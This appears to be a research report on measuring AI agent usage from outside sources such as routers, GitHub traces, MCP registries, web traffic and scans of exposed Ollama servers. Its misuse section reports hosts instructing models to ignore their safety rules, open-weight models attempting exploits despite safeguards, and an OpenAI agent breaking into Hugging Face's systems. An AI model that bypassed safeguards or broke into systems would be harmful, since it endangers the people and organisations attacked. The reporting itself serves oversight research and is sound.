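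Researchers can also assess a scaffold without any logs. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent itself. This could work well for open-source scaffolds such as Codex and OpenClaw. But the code shows only which approval settings are available, and users of the same software can choose opposite ones.

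### Agent identifiers

Unlike a trace, which goes to the customer, an agent identifier is attached to the agent's requests or output so that the recipient can read it. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that the identifier could be a short header on a request to a website or a watermark on an image. If it named the particular agent, an investigator could use it to link the agent to a user and a company.

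The identifier could also link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's underlying model, scaffold, goals and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it. A bank could use the card to decide whether to accept a payment. If many banks counted the cards they received, a regulator could estimate how often agents move money, including agents whose model developers have no records.

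The original proposal relied mainly on deployers, the companies that operate an AI system and serve it to users, because they handle its inputs and outputs. This works when the same company runs the model and the tools. In the payroll example, however, the scaffold sends the commands to the database. Neither developer A nor the cloud company handles them, so only the scaffold can attach an identifier to the action.

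*Visibility into AI Agents* anticipated that a user could build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which seems important enough on its own for its deployer to take special measures. It suggests that providers of tools and services could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. An agent could still avoid this requirement by using a website as a person would, so the requirement would work best where the official interface is much more convenient than the website or where the service already checks people's identity.

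On code hosting sites, the scaffold can determine whether outsiders are able to identify an agent's work. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, has counted about 614,000 pull requests from Cursor's cloud agents. It can identify them because they carry information about the task that produced them. When a programmer uses Cursor's agent in the editor, the pull request appears under the programmer's name and Amplifying can't identify it, even though the agent may have done similar work.

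Governments could encourage wider use of identifiers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that they support identifier standards and work with agent developers to study how people and agents interact. But requiring identifiers has risks. If banks and websites accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have little choice but to use those companies, even ones that logged far more than necessary. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore suggests starting with voluntary standards and free tools, so that people who run their own agents could attach an identifier too. Its model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates.

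## Agents on locally run open-weight models

An agent that uses a locally run open-weight model may work without any outside company processing its requests, whereas at least one processes every request to a model bought from its developer or through a cloud platform. The user downloads the model, runs it on their own computer and holds whatever records exist. Anyone else has to estimate this usage from indirect evidence, such as download counts and internet scans.

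### From a file to an agent

An open-weight model's parameters come as large files, which many people download from Hugging Face. Running the model requires an inference program, which loads the parameters into memory and computes an answer to each prompt. Ollama and llama.cpp are common on personal computers, while vLLM suits servers that answer many requests at once.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, in November 2026. Its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives instructions for running it with vLLM. The user installs vLLM, starts it with a one-line command and sends requests to "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself.

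vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so many scaffolds can switch from a commercial model to a local one with little more than a change of address. The agent's loop then works as usual, with the scaffold running the tools.

None of these steps requires contact with Moonshot. The files come from Hugging Face or a colleague's hard drive, and the inference program and scaffold come from other developers. After the download, the agent can edit files and run tests even if the user disconnects the computer from the internet. If the agent has tools for searching the web or sending email, the websites and mail providers it contacts will have records, but those records may not show which model it used.

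Running a model locally doesn't guarantee that no data leaves the computer. The scaffold may send telemetry to its maker. Some of the instructions for Kimi K3.1 Pro also set the computer to trust code that comes with the model. A user who needs to be certain that no data gets out would have to inspect that code or disconnect the computer from the network.

### Three places to run a downloaded model

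People use "local" and "self-hosted" loosely, and an open-weight model often runs on somebody else's computer. It may run on the user's own machine, on servers the user's company rents, or at a hosting firm that sells access to it. These arrangements leave records with different parties.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on rented GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, in a cloud data centre. It connected the model to a simple agent from Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI. The cloud company would have known how many GPUs CAISI was using and for how long, but it could not have told from those figures alone whether they were running an agent, a chatbot or document translation.

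A company that runs a model on its own servers or on rented bare servers runs the inference program itself, so only that company can easily log the requests. When a company buys a model on Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, Amazon runs the program and counts the tokens.

A hosting firm, by contrast, receives every prompt and could keep it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists models from two such firms, Together and Fireworks, in its data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR looks for a host with zero data retention when it tests an open-weight model, because its test tasks are private. This suggests that some hosts do store text.

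| Where the model runs | Who can log the full text | What another company may learn | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own computer | User | Nothing, unless the software sends telemetry | Nothing |
| Servers that a company rents | The company | Cloud company knows the machines, hours and volume of network traffic | Nothing |
| Hosting firm | Hosting firm and customer | Hosting firm knows the account, times, model and token counts | Nothing, unless the host shares it |

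A developer that sells access to its open-weight model receives requests like any other provider. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach describes using Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Anthropic's scaffold in July 2026, when the weights weren't yet available, so his requests must have gone to a hosted copy. A survey that asked people whether they used an open-weight model would count him together with someone whose prompts never left their own computer.

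A regulator could ask hosting firms for statistics, much as it could ask AWS, but for models on personal computers and rented servers it would have to ask the users.

### What a laptop, a workstation and a server can run

The choice of where to run a model depends largely on memory. The weights alone need roughly

*memory* = *number of parameters* × *bytes per parameter*.

Developers commonly store each model parameter in 16 bits. Users can shrink the model through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs a quarter of the memory but may be somewhat less accurate.

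A small model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB of memory for its weights at 16 bits per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs 5,600 GB at 16 bits and 1,400 GB at 4 bits. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the same figures and concludes that a single consumer machine has practically no chance of running it. Tencent Tech's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* estimates that the 16-bit weights of Kimi K3, which is about the same size, would fill more than 70 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. At 4 bits, they would fill about 18.

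Many open-weight models fall between these extremes. According to a Kimchi blog post on the state of open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, has about 120 billion.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | A machine that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB | Laptop with 16 GB of memory |
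| gpt-oss-120b | 240 GB | 60 GB | Workstation with 96 GB available to the model |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 568 GB | 142 GB | Large workstation or small server with 192 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,200 GB | 800 GB | Server with eight GPUs of 141 GB each |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each |

These machines have more memory than the weights need because the inference program also stores intermediate results for the text it has processed. These results take up more memory as the conversation gets longer. An agent on a long task builds up a long history, so a computer that can run a model for short chats may run out of memory when running the same model as an agent.

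Most of the largest models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters to compute each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This saves much computation but very little memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

The parameters in use affect speed because the computer has to read them from memory for each new token. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, that means reading 4 GB per token, so a laptop that reads 100 GB per second can write at most 25 tokens per second. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens to finish a task would need at least 33 minutes on this laptop, compared with about 8 minutes on a server that writes 100 tokens per second. If autonomy were measured by how long a run lasts, the laptop's agent would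 be rated four times as autonomous for writing the same amount of text.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Local agents can do only what open-weight models can, and the best of these models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. It used a general index that combines many benchmarks, so the figure doesn't specifically measure performance on long tasks with tools.

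METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete would be a better measure. But the newest open-weight model in METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025. A gap calculated from such an old model would be a poor estimate of the current gap.

The most direct recent evidence comes from simulated cyberattacks. In "The Last Ones", a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent must complete a 32-step attack on a fictional company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. On shorter tasks that test individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind.

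The larger gap on the long task could mean that open-weight models are worse at sustained work, but AISI treats this gap as weaker evidence because it has few simulations of this kind. AISI also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 and got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking.

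Kimi K3 improved on both in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3.

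Estimates also depend on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI found a similar difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report and about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, some of which were private.

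The newest results are similarly mixed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, nearly level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But 问舟 also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, which rates models by signs such as praise, corrections and failed commands in real users' sessions. That rank is based on more than 17,500 sessions, so it probably reflects everyday work better than a single benchmark does.

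On long agentic tasks, the best open-weight models are therefore probably about seven months behind the frontier, though most of the evidence comes from hacking. People with ordinary computers are further behind because they can't run those models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the best models of up to a year earlier. All these figures describe what the models can do, and the gap in how much autonomy people give them may be different.

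### Download counts and derivative models

Downloads are the easiest trace to count. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites China's industry ministry as saying that Chinese open-weight models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. That is more than one download for every person alive, so the number of users must be far lower.

Automated fetching is one reason the download count is so high. Suppose a software company tests its product 200 times a day, and each test starts on a blank machine that downloads a small model again. The company adds 73,000 downloads a year without running any agents for customers. A bank that downloads a large model once, copies it to 500 servers and runs agents on them all year adds one download.

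The total is also a poor guide to trends. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported in July that downloads had passed 10 billion. The November report gave the same round number, so the two reports don't show how fast downloads grew in between. Even an exact total could only rise, since it includes downloads of models that people deleted long ago.

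Shares of downloads are somewhat more informative than total downloads because automated fetching affects all models to some degree. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to Xinhua. But small models are easier to fetch and more convenient for automated tests, so download shares probably give them too much weight. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform AtomGit.

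Derivative models are better evidence that somebody has worked with a model. A derivative is a version that someone has adapted, for example by training it further on their own data. Xinhua reports that in March 2026 Alibaba's models had more derivatives on Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined. Singapore's Sea-Lion v4, which focuses on Southeast Asian languages, is based on an Alibaba model.

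Public counts miss derivatives that their makers never publish. People's Daily reports that BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, adapted domestic open-weight models with data from its own factories. The resulting system spots microscopic defects on the production line, works out repairs and directs the equipment to carry them out. If the description is accurate, this is a highly autonomous use with physical effects. Even if BOE published the model, the count would rise by only one, however many panels the system repaired.

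Counts of derivative models can also overstate use, because one enthusiast can upload dozens of slightly different versions that hardly anyone uses. Neither download counts nor derivative counts show whether a model answers questions or runs an agent, or whether anyone supervises that agent.

### A scan of exposed Ollama servers

Internet scans can detect models that are running. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the user can change one setting to make it accept requests from the network. If the computer is reachable from the internet, strangers may then be able to use the model. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for such computers with Censys, a company that scans the internet, and described the results in *Silent Brothers*.

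The scans covered 293 days, apparently from about March to December 2025. They recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts, or reachable computers, in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% of the hosts were in China. When the researchers queried a host, it listed its models and what they could do.

The 175,108 hosts were not all online at once. The scans averaged about 24,700 observations a day, so they found at most that many hosts on an average day. Only 13% of the hosts, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times, but they accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Another 36% appeared just once. Some of these may have been home computers also counted under other internet addresses, if the scan identified hosts by address.

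Consumer and other fixed-line internet providers were the largest category of network, with 56% of hosts. When the researchers grouped the networks differently, large cloud companies and home or telecom networks each accounted for 32%. They couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. It is therefore hard to tell from the scan how many of these models ran in homes and how many on rented servers.

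The models were mostly small. The most common size was between 8 and 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the observed versions were in 4-bit formats. This is consistent with the memory limits of local hardware. Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, by both hosts and observations. Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since then, so the list may now be different.

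More than 48% of the hosts, or about 84,000, advertised support for tool calls. SentinelLABS interprets this as a sign that people had connected these systems to other software, and describes the most persistent hosts as "configured for action". The evidence doesn't establish this, because support for tool calls means only that the model can produce them in a format that a scaffold understands. The inference program doesn't run the tools, and the scan couldn't detect whether a scaffold was attached.

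A person who downloads a model with tool support and uses it only to draft letters would therefore be among the 48%. The figure could also leave out some agents, because a scaffold can have a model write commands as ordinary text instead of in the official format. Finding out which hosts run agents would require their logs, which only their owners have.

The exposed hosts are not a random sample of local use. Most people who run Ollama have no reason to change the default setting, and even when they do, home routers and company firewalls block many outside connections. The scan also left out computers that run llama.cpp or vLLM. People who expose a server may want to share a model with colleagues, or may have exposed it by mistake. Either group could use agents more or less than the average local user.

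The scan therefore gives a minimum for local use, but not a reliable estimate of its total size or the share that involves agents. Nobody has measured what share of Ollama installations are exposed. If it were one in 20, the 24,700 reachable hosts would imply 494,000 installations. If it were one in 200, they would imply 4.94 million.

NewMaxx (2026) reports that the security company Cyera published a later estimate of roughly 300,000 exposed Ollama servers in May 2026. The 70% difference from the earlier scan does not measure growth, because the scan's figure is a total over 293 days, while Cyera estimated how many servers were exposed at the time, possibly by a different method.

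Repeated scans using the same method could still show trends among exposed servers. SentinelLABS found that the average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year. Tracking tool support the same way would show how quickly models that can run agents were spreading among these servers. The results would still depend on how many people left their servers exposed, which a new default setting or a widely reported security flaw could quickly change.

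### Why people run models locally

Privacy is a common reason for running a model locally, and also why records are scarce. AISI, which studies the dangers of open-weight models, says one of their benefits is that people can host them privately without any data returning to the provider. People's Daily says users with very strict privacy requirements can keep the model on their own servers or in a private cloud. A hospital, for instance, could have an agent sort patients' records without trusting another company's retention policy.

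Others choose these models for their lower cost. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, said use of open-weight models had surged because leading closed models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

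But a lower price doesn't always lead people to run the model themselves. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted models, so customers who only want to save money can send their requests to a host, which could log them. Buying a server makes financial sense mainly for those who keep it busy. Some of the growth in the use of open-weight models may therefore come from hosted copies, which model routers can count.

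Running a model locally also gives users control over it. AISI points out that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. A business that had built an agent on Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock in June 2026 would have lost access after three days, while a downloaded model would have kept working. Users can also adapt the model to a particular job, as BOE did.

Some research, including safety research by AISI's Model Transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. Security teams have also used open-weight models for defence. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

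### Misuse without a provider

People who study misuse worry about the same independence. A company that serves a closed model can monitor requests, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI warns that once the weights are public, these options "are lost permanently", because people can remove the safeguards and run copies "on private systems beyond monitoring".

Some people already remove the safeguards. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules. That is about 0.1% of all the hosts, but the researchers could count only instructions that a host revealed in its replies. Such instructions may hardly be necessary for some models. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or attack networks.

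The potential harm also grows as the models improve. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model's provider might notice a customer making such attempts, at least if the customer's contract let it examine related requests together. If a criminal ran GLM-5.3 on private servers, outsiders might have no evidence of the attempts until an attack took place.

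A criminal doesn't need to own the hardware. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could send their requests to exposed servers, whose owners would pay for the electricity. A server in someone's home could also help an attacker disguise malicious traffic as an ordinary household's. The only copy of the attacker's prompts might be in the owner's logs, and an owner who hasn't noticed that the server is open to strangers is unlikely to read those logs.

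People disagree about whether these dangers outweigh the benefits for defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. He says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities" at all.

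SentinelLABS takes a position between them. It accepts that open weights make research and innovation possible, but calls the result a "governance inversion", in which thousands of separate operators are responsible for how the models run while a few labs decide which models they can run. It recommends that the labs keep monitoring their models after release and have ways to coordinate when misuse becomes widespread. Cloud companies can also shut down customers' machines in commercial data centres, but nobody has a comparable contract with a person who runs a model at home.

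## What can be measured without the developers

Researchers can count downloads and scan the internet for exposed servers without asking a model's developer for records. They can also study model routers, registries of agent tools, public code, web traffic and business surveys. These sources cover many developers' models at once, and some include usage that appears in no developer's records. But they variously measure tokens, tools, code changes, page visits, firms or dollars, and none of them measures the number of runs.

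### Tokens that pass through model routers

A model router is a company that forwards customers' requests to many developers' models through a single API, so customers can change models without rewriting their software. OpenRouter, one of the largest, logs the time, model, token count and any tool calls for each request.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses this metadata for more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had no access to prompts or answers. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on topic labels that OpenRouter had made for about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to the labelling in return for a discount.

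One direct sign of agent use is the share of tokens in requests that end in a tool call, which *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) puts at about 15% by late 2025. The average prompt also roughly quadrupled, to more than 6,000 tokens, which could reflect longer agent runs or longer documents.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests over the next 12 months. It uses a different measure, so its figures don't continue the earlier series. OpenRouter now scores each API key monthly from 0 to 1, using seven signals such as how often the key's requests call tools, the time between requests and the number of turns in a conversation. It classes keys that score at least 0.5 as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed.

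Agentic keys accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that their share rose from 8% in October 2025 to 76% in October 2026.

Agents' share of usage depends heavily on the unit. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of spending and 21% of requests. In October, the average agentic request contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average human request. Nearly all of those tokens were input, much of it repeated from earlier requests.

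A conversation is the closest thing to a run in OpenRouter's data, and agents may account for only about 1.4% of conversations. Agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation in October, compared with six for human keys. Of every 100 requests, 21 came from agentic keys. If each turn is one request, those 21 make up about 0.2 of a conversation, while the other 79, counted as human, make up about 13. The agents' true share is probably higher, because some of the 79 came from mixed keys, whose conversations are presumably longer than six turns.

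Agentic keys have longer conversations than human keys partly because OpenRouter uses turns per conversation to decide which keys are agentic. OpenRouter also points out that a person could be closely supervising an agentic key. The score is good evidence that a program is sending requests in a loop, but weak evidence that nobody is checking the program's work.

Routers are also useful for comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Open-weight models had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues thought the share had settled at roughly 30%. A year later it was 78%. There was a similar shift on a second router, Vercel's AI Gateway, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money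 spent on OpenRouter in 2026, because they cost much more per token.

A few models can change these totals substantially. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the most used model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to December 7, 2026, 28% fewer than the week before. That decline of about 30 trillion tokens is more than five times OpenRouter's entire traffic in the first week of December 2025.

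The main limitation of router data is that it leaves out everyone who doesn't use a router. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, estimates that the company handles about 1% of the world's AI model usage, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026). If that is right, OpenRouter's traffic would grow by 50% if it gained another 0.5% of the world's usage. For example, some people may have moved to OpenRouter in April 2026, when Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw within their plans. If so, OpenRouter's agentic share would have risen without anyone starting a new agent.

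Aubakirova and colleagues say their data does not cover company use, local models or closed internal systems. They found that small open-weight models were losing share on OpenRouter, but warned that total use of these models could still be growing, since they are the ones people most often run themselves. The large cloud companies could fill part of the gap by breaking down usage by type of model, but Lambert, who collects data on the adoption of open models, writes in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) that he has not seen them do so. He calls all the existing measurements "incredibly imprecise".

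### Tools that people publish for agents

An agent can act only through its tools, so the tools that people publish and install indicate what agents can do. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A programmer packages one or more tools as an MCP server, a small program that any agent supporting the standard can use.

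Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, searched for public MCP servers on GitHub and on Smithery, a registry for them. He found 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that weren't working servers or didn't clearly list their tools. These 19,388 servers offered 177,436 tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with Claude 81% of the time.

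Action tools made up only 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove most of the rise. Monthly downloads of all the servers grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers. They count installations, so repeated automated installation can inflate them, as it does with model downloads. They leave out remote servers and tools that chatbot makers build in. Stein concludes that the figures may mostly indicate what developers are trying out.

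His method also treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a browser server has 20 tools, 14 that click, type or submit forms and six that only read the page. Each installation counts as 14 uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads pages. Part of the rise from 27% to 65% could therefore come from the popularity of servers that bundle many action tools, rather than from agents taking more actions.

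In this study, Stein measures only the range of actions open to an agent and treats the agent's autonomy as a separate matter.

Tool registries are most useful as an early warning. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which led the Bank of England to work with AISI on the monitoring. A regulator that noticed such a rise could ask specific firms how they supervise these payments.

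This warning may become less useful as agents improve. A browser tool can file a tax return or buy a train ticket, and its download looks the same in both cases. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents write their own tools as needed, because those tools may never reach a registry.

### Commits and pull requests on GitHub

Public code is the most detailed outside source because GitHub keeps agents' work, with dates and often the discussion about it. Programmers save changes in commits and propose them to a project in pull requests.

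Coding agents often leave a label on their work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identifies Codex, Copilot and Cursor by their branch-name prefixes, and Devin by the account that opens its pull requests. Other signs are a line in a commit naming Claude Code as co-author, or a file of agent instructions in the project's folder. The research dataset *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents in 116,211 projects.

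*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 15% to 19% of GitHub projects in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a larger study of 128,018 projects by the same research group, found them in 22% to 29%. When the group repeated the analysis in early April 2026, the share was 26% to 33%. This share can hardly fall, even if people stop using agents, because a project counts as an adopter after a single trace and old commits normally stay in its history.

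Newer projects use agents far more than older ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 and found agents in 72% to 76% of them. Among adopters, the median share of commits with a visible sign of AI help was close to 30%, compared with about 10% in older projects.

The low end of the 72% to 76% range counts only detected projects, and the high end adds an estimate of those missed. The researchers found agent files in 7,680 projects, and 73% of these also had labelled commits. Another 1,510 projects had labelled commits but no agent files, which gives the lower total of 9,190. If labelled commits also reveal only 73% of adopters without agent files, there are about 1,510 ÷ 0.73, or 2,062, such adopters, and the total rises to 9,742. The correction assumes that people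 who leave no files are as likely as others to leave labels on their commits. If some people remove both, even the higher figure is too low.

There is good evidence that many labels are missing. The median commit that Robbes and colleagues classed as human added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. They consider it implausible that people suddenly began writing three times as much per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them. Users can easily turn off Claude Code's signature, and some open-source agents may not sign at all. Cursor's editor agent also leaves its pull requests under the programmer's name.

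The sample probably errs in the other direction. It included only projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars. A project only a few months old is more likely to reach those thresholds if agents write most of it, so the sample may favour heavy users of agents. Many of the new projects are also tools for building or running AI agents, and their authors are not typical programmers. The 72% is therefore a fair description of active new public projects, but not of all new software.

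GitHub also provides some evidence of how people supervise agents, which few outside sources do. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) analysed 25,264 pull requests by agents in 2,361 projects. In the most common arrangement, one developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work. Only a small subset of the projects used agents intensively, so an average over pull requests would mostly describe the habits of a few teams.

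A reviewed pull request doesn't show how long the agent worked alone, and agents that work on private code leave nothing on the public site.

### Visits to websites

*AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (SiliconANGLE, June 2026) reported that agentic bots accounted for 57.4% of web traffic. The figure came from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Cloudflare's chief executive had announced the figure as a milestone for AI agents.

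*terms.txt* (2026) explains that Cloudflare's figure covers all automated requests for web pages, including those from search engines and ordinary scrapers. The security company Imperva, which counts every kind of request in its customers' traffic, put the automated share above 53% in 2025. The two figures are not comparable, and neither isolates AI agents.

Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) describes the non-human majority of traffic as "agent traffic". But of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, 52% collected training data for AI models and over 36% came from bots with several purposes. Less than 12% came from all other crawlers, including pure search crawlers and bots that fetch pages for a user.

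Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* calls this last group "user action" bots and defines them as bots that visit a page for a task directed by a user. They are the closest category to agents. Cloudflare reported that their requests increased more than 15-fold during 2025, but from a very low level. AI bots other than Google's made 4.2% of page requests that year, and Cloudflare reported that user action and undeclared purposes together made up less than 5% of AI bot traffic. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2% of page requests. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods and perhaps slightly different sets of bots, but it is far below 57%.

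Changes in how bots are categorized can also look like trends. Training made up 79% of requests from AI-specific crawlers in July 2025, but only 22% that spring in a broader set that includes mixed-purpose bots. Another of Cloudflare's figures for Anthropic more than halved between late June and July 2026 as the company divided its traffic among separately named bots, according to *terms.txt*. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in these numbers, because it sells website owners tools to block AI companies' bots and negotiate payment from those companies.

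Website owners can count how often AI assistants fetch their pages. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) counts a request as an assistant's fetch if it names ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity as the user's agent and Cloudflare has verified the bot. This method rarely counts other traffic by mistake, but it misses bots that don't identify themselves. It also counts a page fetched to answer a quick question the same as a page fetched during a three-hour run.

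Agents that control a browser are harder to recognise. As *FP-Agent* (2026) explains, they can run in the cloud or on the user's own computer, through an extension such as Claude for Chrome. An agent running through an extension visits sites from the same browser and home connection as the user.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tried to identify browser agents by technical traces instead. The researchers sent known agents to their own web servers to learn what traces the agents left, then looked for the same traces in ordinary traffic from January to May 2026. They found no clear matches. As the researchers expected, most of the visitors were crawlers and security scanners. This doesn't show that browser agents are rare, because an agent that books flights or fills in forms has little reason to visit a research server.

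Most verified bots, such as ChatGPT's, also belong to model developers, who already have records of what their own products do. Web traffic therefore adds least to what is known about usage that no single developer sees, which is where outside evidence would be most useful.

### Surveys and spending

Surveys can cover private systems because researchers ask the people who run them. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom were using agents. It found that 68% of those who deployed agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Of the outside sources, this survey comes closest to measuring autonomy.

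This result and the 112 turns per conversation on OpenRouter's agentic keys can both be right, despite the large difference. The practitioners were describing a limit on steps between human interventions, and a conversation of 112 turns may contain many interventions. The survey is also small, and respondents may have reported their company's official rule rather than what happens in practice.

Most larger surveys are less specific and, according to Stein, often fail to distinguish using an agent from using a chatbot. Business surveys such as the US Census Bureau's also count firms, so a shop where one person drafts letters with a chatbot adds as much to the total as a bank with thousands of agents. A firm that has already answered yes can give its agents much more autonomy without changing the result.

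Estimates of spending rise when a firm uses more AI. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that companies spent $177 billion on deploying AI this year, more than four times the whole market a year earlier. Menlo invests in Anthropic and benefits if people believe the market is growing quickly. The total also doesn't separate agents from other uses of AI.

Spending is also a poor guide to the amount of work, because prices change. Between early January and late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold, but spending on them grew only 8.4-fold because the average price per token fell by 84%.

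### Why the trends cannot be averaged

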